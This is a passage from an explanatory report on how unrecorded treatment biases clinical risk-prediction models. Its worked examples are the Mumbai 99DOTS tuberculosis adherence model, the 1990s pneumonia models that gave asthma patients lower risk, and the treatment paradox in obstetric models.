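| A, not visited | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| B, visited | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| B, not visited | 950 | 190 | 20% |

They could read the untreated risks directly from the second and fourth rows. Coston and colleagues recommend essentially this approach, training the model only on people who did not get the intervention. It works under the three conditions from the dialysis paper, of which exchangeability is often the hardest to meet. The estimate for A is somewhat less precise because it now depends on 200 patients instead of 1,000.

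The log would also correct the test set. Inverse probability weighting lets unvisited patients represent all patients by giving each one more weight. One in five patients in A had no visit, so each of them counts five times, and their 80 hospital stays become 400. Each unvisited patient in B counts about 1.05 times, so their 190 stays become 200. The total is 600, which matches the correct model's prediction.

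In the simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, this method brought the ratio of observed to expected events back to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 12 scenarios where the data included everything that influenced treatment. It worked less well for the AUC when nearly everyone above 18% risk was treated. Too few untreated high-risk patients remained to represent the treated ones, and the AUC was 0.57 instead of 0.67.

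Records of who got a visit are not enough to estimate untreated risk if the reasons for the visits are missing. Suppose half of group A live alone and have an untreated risk of 60%, while the other half have a risk of 20%, and the data don't record who lives alone. Workers know who does, and they visit all 500 of them and 300 of the rest. The 200 unvisited patients are all from the lower-risk half, and 40 of them go into hospital. The developer concludes from these 200 that the untreated risk in A is 20%, the same as in B, when it is still 40% on average.

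The simulations also included this problem, and weighting for treatment could make the results worse. When a strong hidden predictor also influenced treatment, the ratio was 0.76 if the researchers ignored treatment and 0.38 after they weighted for it.

In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied how unrecorded reasons for helping someone affect risk rankings. Their motivating example is housing for homeless people, where a caseworker may learn in conversation that someone has experienced domestic violence, give that person priority, and never log the reason. They took 15 public datasets, treated the real outcomes as what would happen without help, and simulated staff who knew more than the data contained. They compared each model's ranking with the best possible one, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical.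 The correlation for weighting was 0.79 with no hidden knowledge, 0.67 with a moderate amount, and 0.49 with the most they tried.

In that last setting, which is extreme, someone heading for a bad outcome had about 55 times the odds of getting help as someone with the same recorded facts who was not heading for one. But a method that Edmonds and colleagues designed for the problem raised the correlation only to 0.51, though it improved calibration more. In all of these simulations, the researchers had a complete and accurate record of who got help.

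## Tuberculosis patients in Mumbai: calls, texts and home visits that were not logged

Researchers can try to correct for the help patients received if they know who got it. Killian and colleagues had almost no such record for tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, because the programme's staff texted, called and visited patients but rarely logged it. To build a model for choosing which patients health workers should visit, they trained it only on periods when, as far as they could tell, nobody would have made a home visit.

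### A phone number behind every dose

Tuberculosis is usually curable, but patients must take pills for at least six months, and those who stop early can fall ill again or develop drug-resistant disease. The traditional safeguard is directly observed therapy, in which patients travel to a health centre and swallow the pills in front of a health worker. When patients in India took the medicine at most three times a week, this meant more than 40 trips. When the government switched to daily doses, officials feared daily travel would be too much for patients.

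A phone system called 99DOTS offered a cheap way to check on tuberculosis patients from a distance (Cross, Gupta and colleagues, 2019, *99DOTS*). Staff seal each pack of pills in a paper envelope. To take out a dose, the patient breaks a perforated flap, which has a phone number on the back. She calls the number free of charge and hears an automated "thank you" before the call ends. The system identifies her by the phone she calls from and counts the dose as taken. The Indian version uses 60 different numbers, so a patient who hasn't opened the pack can't easily know which one to dial.

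Under the general guidelines in Mumbai, if the patient doesn't call and hasn't taken her medicine by the afternoon, she and her health worker both get a text message. If she still hasn't taken it some time later, the worker phones her. If she doesn't respond for a number of days, a worker may visit her at home.

### What the programme recorded

Mumbai introduced 99DOTS for all its public-sector tuberculosis patients in February 2017. The data that Killian and colleagues received run from then until September 2018 and cover 16,975 patients at 252 health centres. Of the 2,169,976 doses recorded, patients reported 1,459,908 by phone, and health workers entered the other 710,068, about a third, by hand. A worker might do this after a network failure had stopped a patient from calling for a week.

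The data also include each patient's age band, weight band, sex and health centre, and the treatment outcome for those who had finished. They mostly don't record the texts, calls and visits. The software logged each action a worker took on a patient's entry in the dashboard, the screen workers use to follow their patients. But there were few of these log entries, and a worker could easily visit a patient without touching the dashboard.

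### The patient who misses a week

Killian and colleagues illustrate the danger with a patient who misses her medicine for a week, then takes it properly the following week after a health worker steps in. The data show the bad week and the good one, but not the health worker's intervention.

A naive model trained on many patients like her would learn that patients who miss doses for a week tend to take their medicine as prescribed the following week. It would give the next such patient a low risk score. Staff who trusted the score would not intervene, and she would probably go on missing doses.

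This is the error πδ from the previous section, and it is at its largest here because workers concentrate their visits on patients who have stopped taking their pills. Nobody knows how large it was in Mumbai, because Killian and colleagues had no count of the visits and no estimate of their effect.

### Finding weeks without a visit

The researchers first separated home visits, the scarce resource that the model was meant to allocate, from calls and texts. They assumed that calls and texts cost little enough for workers to reach many patients, and did not try to remove the effects of these contacts.

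The researchers then had to work out who would have had a visit. Official guidance was little help, because India's 2005 manual told workers to visit after a single missed dose, but later guides from the national programme and the World Health Organization leave the decision to the worker. In discussions in Mumbai, the researchers learned that workers gave priority to patients who were missing doses. The researchers therefore used the dashboard, which gives every patient one of two attention levels each day.

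| Doses missed in the last 7 days | Attention level |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | MEDIUM |
| 2 or 3 | Same as the day before |
| 4 or more | HIGH |

Their intervention proxy, the recorded sign from which they inferred unrecorded visits, was the HIGH level. They assumed that a patient at HIGH might get a visit on any given day and that a patient at MEDIUM would not. (The dashboard has one exception. If a worker has made a note about a patient in the last seven days, it shows MEDIUM whatever the number of missed doses. This sits awkwardly with the assumption, because a patient whom a worker has just dealt with may well have had a visit, but it affects fewer than 1% of the levels.)

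For a patient at MEDIUM today, the model uses the past seven days of calls, her background and her earlier habits to predict whether she will move to HIGH at any time in the next seven days. Her label is 1 if she does.

In the week ending on day 7, a hypothetical patient missed one dose, on day 6. The model makes its prediction at the end of day 7.

| Day | Dose reported | Missed in last 7 days | Level at end of day | Visit possible that day |
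| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Yes | 1 | MEDIUM | No |
| 8 | No | 2 | MEDIUM | No |
| 9 | Yes | 2 | MEDIUM | No |
| 10 | No | 3 | MEDIUM | No |
| 11 | No | 4 | HIGH | No |
| 12 | Yes | 4 | HIGH | Yes |
| 13 | Yes | 3 | HIGH | Yes |
| 14 | Yes | 3 | HIGH | Yes |

She turns HIGH at the end of day 11, which fixes her label at 1. A worker could visit her on day 12 at the earliest, too late to change the label. If she had stayed at MEDIUM until day 14, her label would have been 0, and by assumption she would have had no visit all week. In both cases, no visit can fall between the prediction and the event that decides the label.

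The choice of label matters as much as the choice of patients. If the developers had instead labelled her by whether she was missing doses at the end of the second week, her label would have been 0, because she took her pills on days 12 to 14. She may have taken them because a worker came on day 12, in which case the visit would have made her look safe.

Killian and colleagues looked for situations in which no patients get a visit (π = 0 in the notation of the earlier sections). The observed risk then equals the untreated risk, at least as far as visits are concerned, so no adjustment is needed.

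The drawback is that the model doesn't score patients who are already at HIGH. The woman who missed a whole week is one of them, so the method protects her by excluding her from both the training data and the scoring. Killian and colleagues reason that workers already know about these patients and that the model is meant to identify the next ones. That seems fair, but a worker with 30 patients at HIGH and time for five visits still has to choose among them without risk scores.

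### The results

To build the training data, the researchers cut each patient's history into 14-day sequences, using seven days for input and seven for observing the label. They left out the first week and the last day of treatment, when patients are in contact with staff anyway. They also dropped sequences in which a worker had entered more than two doses by hand during the input week, because this suggested contact outside the phone system.

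Finally, they dropped every sequence with no missed dose in the input week. These sequences made up most of the data, but almost none came from patients who later turned HIGH. Of the remaining 16,015 samples, 2,437 (15%) were positive.

Their best model was a neural network called LEAP, which processes the week's calls in order and combines them with 29 other facts about the patient. Some of these describe habits, such as whether she calls at the same time every morning. In one case the researchers examined, a patient missed two days and then made three calls in one day, apparently to catch up, and this irregular pattern raised her score.

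They compared LEAP with 99DOTS's built-in method, which counts the doses missed in the last week. They used that method to flag every patient with three missed doses, then set LEAP's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the test set.

| | Patients caught before turning HIGH | Missed doses caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting missed doses | 204 | 204 |
| LEAP | 248 | 360 |
| Improvement | 21.6% | 76.5% |

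The second column counts the doses that patients missed after the flag and before they turned HIGH. The simple count catches one per patient, presumably because someone who has missed three doses turns HIGH at the next one. LEAP catches about 1.5 per patient because it often flags patients earlier. A worker would have had a chance to prevent these misses, but the data can't show whether a visit would have done so.

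LEAP also raised fewer false alarms than the simple count when it was set to find more of the patients. To catch 80% of those who would turn HIGH, LEAP flagged 41% of those who wouldn't, compared with 63% for the simple count. That would still mean a lot of unnecessary visits, because with 15% of samples positive, LEAP raises nearly three false alarms for each correct one.

I'm not certain of the exact size of the advantage. The researchers shuffled all the data before setting aside a quarter for testing. If they shuffled samples rather than patients, weeks from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. That overlap could help a model that uses patients' personal habits, but not a simple count.

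They also trained a version of LEAP to plan a worker's week, choosing one area to visit each day to reach as many patients as possible on or before the day of their first missed dose. This version reached about 15% more of them than the ordinary LEAP, even though it had a lower AUC than both LEAP and the simple count. This is another reason not to judge a model for rationing visits by its AUC.

### Did workers visit only HIGH patients?

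The method depends on the assumption about who got visits. Killian and colleagues based it on conversations and the design of the dashboard, and had no list of real visits to check it against. They call it conservative, which is true for patients at HIGH. Many of them probably never got a visit, and leaving them all out loses data without biasing the labels. But visits to patients at MEDIUM would bias the labels, and there are several reasons to suspect that some took place.

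The attention level was only one of the things workers could see. Cross and colleagues describe an app that could also sort patients by days since the last dose, or pick out those who had called two days ago but not yesterday. They later added a list of suggested tasks, because workers had found it hard to turn the coloured calendar into a plan. *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that a task could be a call or a home visit to someone who had missed "a few doses in a row". A patient who has missed three doses in a row can still be at the MEDIUM attention level.

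Workers may not have closely followed any rule for choosing patients. Thomas and colleagues interviewed 62 patients and 31 health staff in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore in 2017 and 2018. One man said that staff had come to his home four or five times. Another had heard that they would come, "but they never came." Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues worked with India's national programme on a later model. Their 2022 paper, *Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale*, reports that field staff are not known to follow standard rules for choosing patients.

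A few visits to patients at MEDIUM would bias the model only slightly. Suppose that 60% of patients with three missed doses would turn HIGH without a visit and 20% would after a visit, and that workers visited a quarter of them. The observed risk would be 50% instead of 60%, and these patients would still rank well above those who had missed one dose. The error would become serious if workers visited most of them, but that seems unlikely because the same workers also had to see the HIGH patients.

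Doses entered by hand may be a bigger problem. Workers can add them afterwards, which changes the history that determines the attention levels. For example, a patient might turn HIGH, and a worker might visit her, learn that she took some of the pills without calling, and correct the calendar. If the researchers calculated the levels from the corrected calendar, she would appear to have stayed at MEDIUM, and the visit would fall inside a week that they counted as free of visits. Their limit of two manual doses applies to the input week, not the week that decides the label.

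### Calls, texts and earlier visits

Killian and colleagues state that their method leaves the effects of calls and texts in the data. LEAP's score is the risk that a patient will turn HIGH with the usual calls and texts but without a visit. The score is suitable for allocating visits if the calls and texts continue, but not for deciding whom to stop calling. For this reason, the researchers recommend using it to target calls and texts only when these are added to the usual ones.

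Texts may not have mattered much. In 2016, Cross and colleagues surveyed 105 patients who had both tuberculosis and HIV, and 72% said they didn't use text messages. Calls from health workers may have mattered more. *Improving Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence Support*, a study of another support service, found that patients were more likely to confirm their doses when a supporter sent them personal messages. A worker with more than 100 patients can't call them all every day, so calls probably went to selected patients too. If workers mainly called patients who had missed two or three doses, a phone call protected some of the patients whom the model classifies as safe without help.

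An earlier visit can also affect whether a patient takes her doses after she has returned to MEDIUM. For example, the patient who missed days 1 to 7 might get a visit on day 8 and take every dose from then on. The number of missed doses in her seven-day window would fall by one each day, so she would stay at HIGH through day 12 and return to MEDIUM on day 13, with one missed dose left in the window. She would then be eligible for the training data, five days after the visit. If she keeps taking her pills for the next week because of what the worker told her, her label is 0, and the model learns from her as a patient who missed a dose and recovered without help.

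Killian and colleagues ensure that no visit falls between the prediction and the label, but a visit could still fall just before the prediction. Dropping anyone who had been at HIGH in the previous few weeks would be a simple safeguard, but it would shrink the dataset and remove people who are probably at high risk of stopping again.

The proxy would also fail once the programme started using the model. Workers would then visit patients at MEDIUM because of their scores, so the next batch of data would have no weeks known to be free of visits unless somebody logged the visits or withheld some at random.

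### The six-month model has no such protection

The researchers built another model that predicts the outcome of treatment from its first 35 days. They counted death, treatment failure and dropping out as unfavourable outcomes. Of the 4,167 patients in the data, 433 had an unfavourable outcome. To catch 80% of these, LEAP had to flag 42% of the other patients, while simple counts of missed doses had to flag 70%.

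Screening out patients who received help isn't possible here, because nearly every patient sees a health worker in person several times over six months. That would leave almost no patients to train the model on, and Killian and colleagues say that the effects of intervention remain in it. Its scores therefore estimate risk under the care patients in Mumbai were receiving at the time.

The paper suggests two uses for the model, one suited to observed risk and the other sometimes requiring untreated risk. Health officials could use the forecasts to decide where to hire more staff. Since this adds to existing care, a forecast under current care is a reasonable guide. Health workers could also use the scores to decide which patients to put first. If that means taking time away from patients with low scores, it is the mistake that the rest of the paper warns against.

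### An argument without a measurement

Killian and colleagues make a strong case that a naive model could do harm in Mumbai, but they didn't train one. They compared LEAP with a count of missed doses, testing both on the screened weeks. LEAP predicted better on those weeks, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the screening achieved.

The researchers could have trained the same network on all the weeks and counted how many patients changed places in the ranking. A small change would have suggested that the problem was minor in practice, though the comparison wouldn't have measured harm, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patients without their visits.

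The bias may have been minor. As the two-group example showed, unrecorded help reverses a ranking only if it reaches most of the high-risk group and works well. In the interviews, some patients complained that nobody had called or visited. If only one in five patients at HIGH had a visit, a naive model would underestimate the group's risk but would most likely still put these patients near the top of the ranking.

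### A call is not a dose

The labels have another weakness, unrelated to visits. A patient's label becomes HIGH when the system has no record of four doses, but the patient may have taken some or all of them.

Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured the difference in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*. They made unannounced visits, on randomly chosen days, to patients from 11 clinics in Mumbai and 5 in Chennai and Vellore, and tested their urine for isoniazid, a standard tuberculosis drug. The test nearly always detects a dose taken 6 to 48 hours earlier. They tested about 650 patients, excluded 8% because their only recorded doses fell at times when the test is unreliable, and analysed the remaining 597. A review of such studies, *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, gives the counts.

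| | Drug in urine | No drug in urine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient had called | 368 | 28 |
| Patient had not called | 157 | 44 |

Most patients were taking their pills, whether they called or not. Of the 201 who hadn't called, 44 had no drug in their urine, so a worker who followed up ten of them would find about two who had stopped taking their pills. Of the 72 patients with no drug in their urine, 28 had called.

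The Mumbai patients, none of whom had HIV, were even more likely to be taking their medicine. Of the 86 who hadn't called, 11 had no drug in their urine. These 86 had reported no dose for more than three days, which is close to the four unreported doses in a week that make a patient HIGH, so false alarms were probably common at HIGH too. But the test can't show that someone is skipping every second dose, and about a fifth of eligible patients declined to take part or couldn't be found at home. Those patients may well have been the ones who had stopped taking their medicine.

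The interviews help explain both kinds of error. Many patients shared a phone with their family and couldn't call when a son or daughter had it at work. Some hid the calls, or their pills, from relatives who didn't know about the illness. One woman took the tablets to work and left the envelope with her son, who made the calls for her. Another patient's daughter dialled all the numbers on a strip at once after the strip was finished.

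Doses entered by health workers raise recorded adherence without making the record better at identifying patients who have stopped. Cross and colleagues report that among Mumbai patients who called at least once, 39% called for at least 80% of their doses. With the workers' entries added, 87% reached that level. In the urine study, the workers' entries raised the share of pill-takers correctly identified from 70% to 85%, but lowered the share of non-takers correctly identified from 61% to 39%. Thomas and colleagues suspect that patients don't like to admit to a health worker that they have stopped. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, which used a different definition, reports a similar fall in the share of non-takers correctly identified, from 70% to 33%.

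LEAP was trained on the combined record, which counts both patients' calls and workers' entries as doses. It therefore predicts whether the dashboard will show four missing doses, and some of the patients it flags will be taking their pills but tired of calling. Killian and colleagues knew about this group. Nearly 15% of patients with a known result had a favourable one despite calling on fewer than a quarter of days.

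They tried to identify these patients from the first week of treatment. Counting missed doses was no better than guessing, but counting the doses that workers had entered by hand did almost as well as their machine-learning models. They suggest moving such patients to another way of monitoring. This would save workers some pointless trips, but it wouldn't correct the labels.

### After 2019

The model was not yet in use when the paper came out, and its developers hoped to test it in the field with Mumbai's tuberculosis office. No such test appears to have been published. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview from the same research group, describes field trials of the group's work on poaching patrols and on HIV prevention among homeless young people, but for tuberculosis it gives only results on past data.

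In a later, larger project, Kulkarni and colleagues used 2020 records of 678,952 patients in four Indian states to predict who would interrupt treatment for 30 days or more. About 3% did. In the second half of the year, the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 5,587 who interrupted treatment, compared with 2,974 for the best simple rule. The paper describes these patients as saved, which assumes that extra care would have kept all of them in treatment.

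This outcome has a clearer meaning than four missing phone calls, but the label covers months in which staff were making home visits, and the main paper describes no adjustment for them. The most important input shows why that might matter. It was whether the programme had the patient's bank details, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the patient was receiving monthly government payments. They believe these payments help people stay in treatment, so a patient may have a low risk score because of the money. An official who used the scores to decide whose payments to stop would be making the Mumbai mistake with a recorded intervention.

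Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by proposing a safer use, in which everyone keeps standard care and high-risk patients get more. They say staff should not deny care to anyone who would otherwise receive it. As the previous section described, even a naive model can be useful in this case. They were planning pilots in several cities and states. *How AI is helping health workers bridge the follow up gap*, an undated article by Wadhwani AI, the institute that led the work, describes health workers in the northern state of Haryana and the importance of predicting early who will drop out.

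### Do the digital tools improve treatment?

Trials of 99DOTS and similar tools have mostly found no effect on whether patients recover. *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes* (2023) compared about 16,000 patients treated before or after the system arrived in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Treatment succeeded for 93.1% of patients before and 92.9% after. Only a third of the later patients ever called. Treatment succeeded for 94.8% of those who called and 92.0% of those who didn't, but staff had offered 99DOTS to patients who seemed likely to manage it, so the system may not have caused the difference.

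The same article summarises a randomised trial in Uganda that found no improvement overall, and a comparison of HIV clinics in Karnataka, in southern India, where patients did worse at clinics with 99DOTS. The Karnataka result is hard to interpret because the clinics had changed their drug schedule and taken over tuberculosis care at the same time.

The largest recent evidence comes from ASCENT, a set of trials run from 2021 to 2023 in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine. The trials randomly assigned health facilities to usual care or to digital monitoring with smart pillboxes or labels similar to those of 99DOTS. Staff gave more support to patients who missed more doses. *Rates and Risk Factors for On‐Treatment Mortality Among a Cohort of Adults*, a later analysis of the data, reports that treatment results did not improve in any of the five countries.

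Muniyandi, Salam and Nagarajan (2026) are more optimistic in *Patient-centered and technology-enabled strategies to improve tuberculosis treatment adherence*. They conclude that digital tools can make monitoring cheaper and support existing care, and they cite better results for video calls and pillboxes. However, one of the figures they present as adherence with 99DOTS, 93% in Himachal Pradesh, is the share of patients whose treatment succeeded. That share was the same before 99DOTS was introduced.

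The trials don't show that the outreach has no effect, so we can't conclude from them that δ is close to zero and a naive model would be harmless. They compared digital monitoring with usual care, which often included close supervision, and none compared patients who got a home visit with similar patients who didn't. A visit could also get a patient to take her pills the next week, which is what LEAP's label depends on, without changing how her treatment ends.

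*The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults* describes a South African trial in which every patient got a box that recorded each opening. In half of the 18 clinics, missed openings led to a text, a call or a home visit. In the other half, the boxes only recorded openings, and nobody watched the data as they came in. Data from these clinics should show how often patients skip doses when no one responds, which is the information that the Mumbai records lack.

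ISRCTN's *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment* (2026), a public registry entry, describes another trial in India. Researchers randomly assigned 1,081 patients to daily toll-free calls, a smart pillbox or a monthly check when they refill their prescription. The entry lists no results yet and gives October 2026 as the completion date. In the two groups with daily monitoring, staff are supposed to phone a patient after three days in a row without a signal and visit the patient's home after seven. If staff follow this rule, anyone who later trains a model on the data will know when each visit was due, which Killian and colleagues had to guess.

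## The same error in hospital care and patient outreach

The best-known example of this error comes from pneumonia models of the 1990s, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. According to one of the developers, the likely reason was that patients with asthma received intensive care. Hospitals recorded this care, unlike the home visits in Mumbai, but the models did not include it as an input. Researchers have since suspected similar errors in models for childbirth, where the care missing from the models was also on record.

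### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which covered 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 10.86% died. From more than 250 recorded findings, clinical experts chose 46 inputs, such as age, breathing rate, blood results and whether the patient had asthma. None of the 46 showed whether a patient went to intensive care. The label was death in hospital within 60 days.

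The team trained several kinds of model on these data. The most accurate was a neural network, but nobody could understand how it worked. Others were easier to understand, including logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input, and a program that learned if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Logistic regression also gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk. The team assumed the neural network had learned the same thing, and worried about what else it might have learned. They decided it was too risky to use on patients and went ahead with models they could understand.

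The 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule-learning program, doesn't mention it either. The story of the rule's discovery therefore comes from later accounts by Caruana, a member of the team. The pattern is better documented, because Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same data in 2015 and found it again.

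They explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, they write, these patients would have a much higher risk. A doctor who sent them home because of their low risk scores would be withholding the treatment that had made those scores low.

A more basic limitation was that all 14,199 patients were in hospital, so for hospital care π was 1 and the observed risk was the treated risk, p1. The data included no patients at home, so they could not be used to estimate p0, the risk without hospital care. To use the models, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption, and Ambrosino and colleagues list it as a limitation. The assumption is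 wrong for any patient whose risk is low only because of hospital care.

The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% or less among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules met that target, labelling 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had been treated in hospital, so the test can't show how many would have died at home.

Cooper and colleagues rejected a trial that would send patients home at random, because some severely ill people would have gone without hospital care. They suggested giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing how their patients fared. The group also moved to a dataset that included people treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used it to predict a broader outcome that counted some intensive care admissions as well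 as deaths. They said they chose this outcome because doctors consider more than the risk of death when deciding where to treat someone.

### Was intensive care the reason?

The 2015 paper presents the explanation as fact. Caruana (2017) is more cautious in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalling that the project's doctors thought patients with asthma had probably received faster and more intensive treatment, and had probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier.

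The models were meant to guide decisions about whether to send patients home, so it matters why patients with asthma did well. If intensive care kept them alive, sending them home would be dangerous. If they did well because they sought help early or were already using an inhaler, they might keep some of that advantage at home.

Data from the 2009 flu pandemic offer a partial check. Myles and colleagues studied about 1,500 people with flu in British hospitals. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. The researchers concluded that patients with asthma did better because they had more often used inhaled steroids and had come to hospital earlier.

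The figures are less decisive than that conclusion, and something else may also have protected the patients with asthma. Their odds of a severe outcome were 49% lower before adjustment and 38% lower after it, but the uncertainty range for the adjusted figure was from 64% lower to 5% higher. MDedge's *Asthma blunted worst H1N1 outcomes*, a news report on an earlier analysis of the same patients, gives a 45% reduction after adjustment.

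Evidence on the inhalers is also mixed. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* found no link between inhaled steroids and death in 473 pneumonia patients with lung disease, but only ten of them died, so the study could easily have missed a link.

The flu studies don't fit easily with the idea that patients with asthma survived because more of them went to intensive care. In the British data, flu patients with asthma were less likely than other flu patients to need intensive care or die. Jha, Dunning and colleagues found that 15% of flu patients with asthma needed a ventilator, compared with 37.6% of those without, in *Patterns of systemic and local inflammation in patients with asthma*. But these patients were British, had a different illness and were treated at least two decades later, so American doctors in 1987 may well have acted differently.

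*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compares patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who were all critically ill. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Access to intensive care can't explain that gap, though the figures aren't adjusted for age or other illnesses.

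Patients with asthma may also differ from other pneumonia patients in ways unrelated to treatment. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, 139 of whom had asthma. Those with asthma were on average nine years younger, less severely ill on arrival and less likely to smoke. The Pittsburgh models could allow for age and many signs of severity, but their inputs did not include smoking. In this study, patients with asthma died about as often as the others, so asthma isn't linked to lower mortality everywhere.

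Reviews of Covid-19 studies are similarly divided. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found 22% lower odds of death among Spanish patients with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* found 13% lower odds across seven studies, a difference that could have been due to chance. A lower risk may even have a biological cause, since *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* suggests that allergic airway disease itself can protect against a dangerous combination of infections.

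Better care probably explains some of the asthma pattern, but nobody has shown how much. The low scores are still unsafe to act on, because a patient sent home might not get needed oxygen. In the British flu data, 36% of patients with asthma needed oxygen on admission, compared with 26% of the others.

### Chronic lung disease and chest pain

The 2015 model is a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, then adds up the results. Each curve shows how its input changes the score. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression.

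Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care was the cause, as with asthma, but they didn't test this. In the 2017 talk, Caruana gives heart disease as another example. The 1990s team had missed these patterns because the rule-learning program produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

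The chest pain result may have another explanation. The 1997 paper calls this input pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. Caruana suggests that patients with chest pain were already in regular contact with doctors, which would fit a history of heart trouble better than pleuritic pain. But a sharp pain could also bring someone to hospital sooner.

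Newer data show a similar but weak pattern for chronic lung disease. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* reports that, among pneumonia patients in Missouri hospitals, 16.5% of those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common form of lung damage, died, compared with 18.6% of those without it. The margins of error overlap, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the groups.

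### Repairing the pneumonia model

The simplest repair Caruana and colleagues discuss is to delete asthma from the inputs and retrain the model. But other inputs, such as wheezing and a count of the patient's diseases that includes asthma, carry some of the same information, so the retrained model can still give patients with asthma low scores. Even if it couldn't, it would score them like similar patients without asthma, which is too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

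Developers could instead remove patients with asthma from the training data. The model would then learn nothing from their unusually good outcomes, but it would also have no data on their risk. It could still score a new patient with asthma, based entirely on people without it. A safer version would not score such patients and would leave the decision to a doctor.

Another option is to change the label to 1 for every patient with asthma, as if all of them had died. This would raise their scores, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it confuses receiving care with dying. The scores would no longer be probabilities of death. The false deaths could also distort other parts of the model. If patients with asthma were younger than average, as in the study by Terraneo and colleagues, the model could overestimate the risk for younger patients.

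Caruana and colleagues favour fixing the problem by editing the finished model. In an additive model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Nobody retrains the model afterwards, so wheezing and the other inputs can't take over the effect of the deleted term. This is presumably why Caruana advises developers to keep a troublesome input in the data and edit its effect later.

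The difficulty is choosing the new value. The model adds its terms in log odds, where a total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Suppose the model has learned a value of −0.4 for asthma, and a patient's other terms add up to −2.2.

| Value of the asthma term | Predicted risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| −0.4, as learned | 7% |
| 0, term removed | 10% |
| +0.4 | 14% |
| +1.0 | 23% |

The hospital data can't show which of the last three rows is closest to the risk at home. An expert can be fairly sure that asthma shouldn't lower the score, but has to guess how much asthma should raise it. The edited model would also probably look less accurate than the faulty one on the original test set, for the same reasons as in the two-group example.

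All these repairs depend on somebody noticing the problem. Most doctors would question a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but other curves are harder to judge. In the 2015 model, for instance, the risk of death jumps around age 86. Caruana and colleagues say that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of the model.

### Fever and blood pressure in childbirth

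Researchers who build prediction models for pregnancy call this error the treatment paradox. A warning sign looks harmless or even protective because staff respond to it with effective treatment. *The treatment paradox*, a set of research notes from a project on birth outcomes, gives several examples.

One of them, from Schuit and colleagues, concerns fever during labour. Fever can lead to metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the baby's blood. It also prompts doctors to deliver by caesarean, which can prevent the acidosis. In a model that leaves out caesareans, fever therefore appears to protect the baby. According to the notes, including caesareans should reverse this result and show fever as a risk.

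The other main example is pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure that can harm both mother and baby. In one model of its complications, blood pressure did not emerge as a predictor. Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction models in obstetrics*, suggest that women with high blood pressure had received drugs or an early delivery, which prevented the complications. A model without blood pressure could fail to identify the women who most need treatment. This explanation is plausible, but the notes for this report give no estimate of how much treatment changed the result.

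Birth records normally show whether the mother had a caesarean, and hospitals usually record blood pressure drugs, so developers can try corrections that were impossible in Mumbai. Cheong-See and colleagues asked a panel of 24 experts to consider the options.

The most direct remedy is to add treatment as an input. *Obstetric studies identifying risk factors with treatment paradox* reports that the developers of PREP, a pair of models for early-onset pre-eclampsia, included whether a woman was on blood pressure drugs or magnesium sulphate (which prevents seizures) at the start. Those inputs don't cover treatment that begins later, which is the drop-in problem described earlier. PREP's developers fairly describe its predictions as risks under current care.

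Adding treatment as an input has other difficulties. If a drug helps women with very high blood pressure more than other women, the model needs an extra term for the combination of the drug and very high blood pressure. When several signs together determine who gets treated, the number of combinations grows quickly, and estimating their effects reliably requires a very large dataset.

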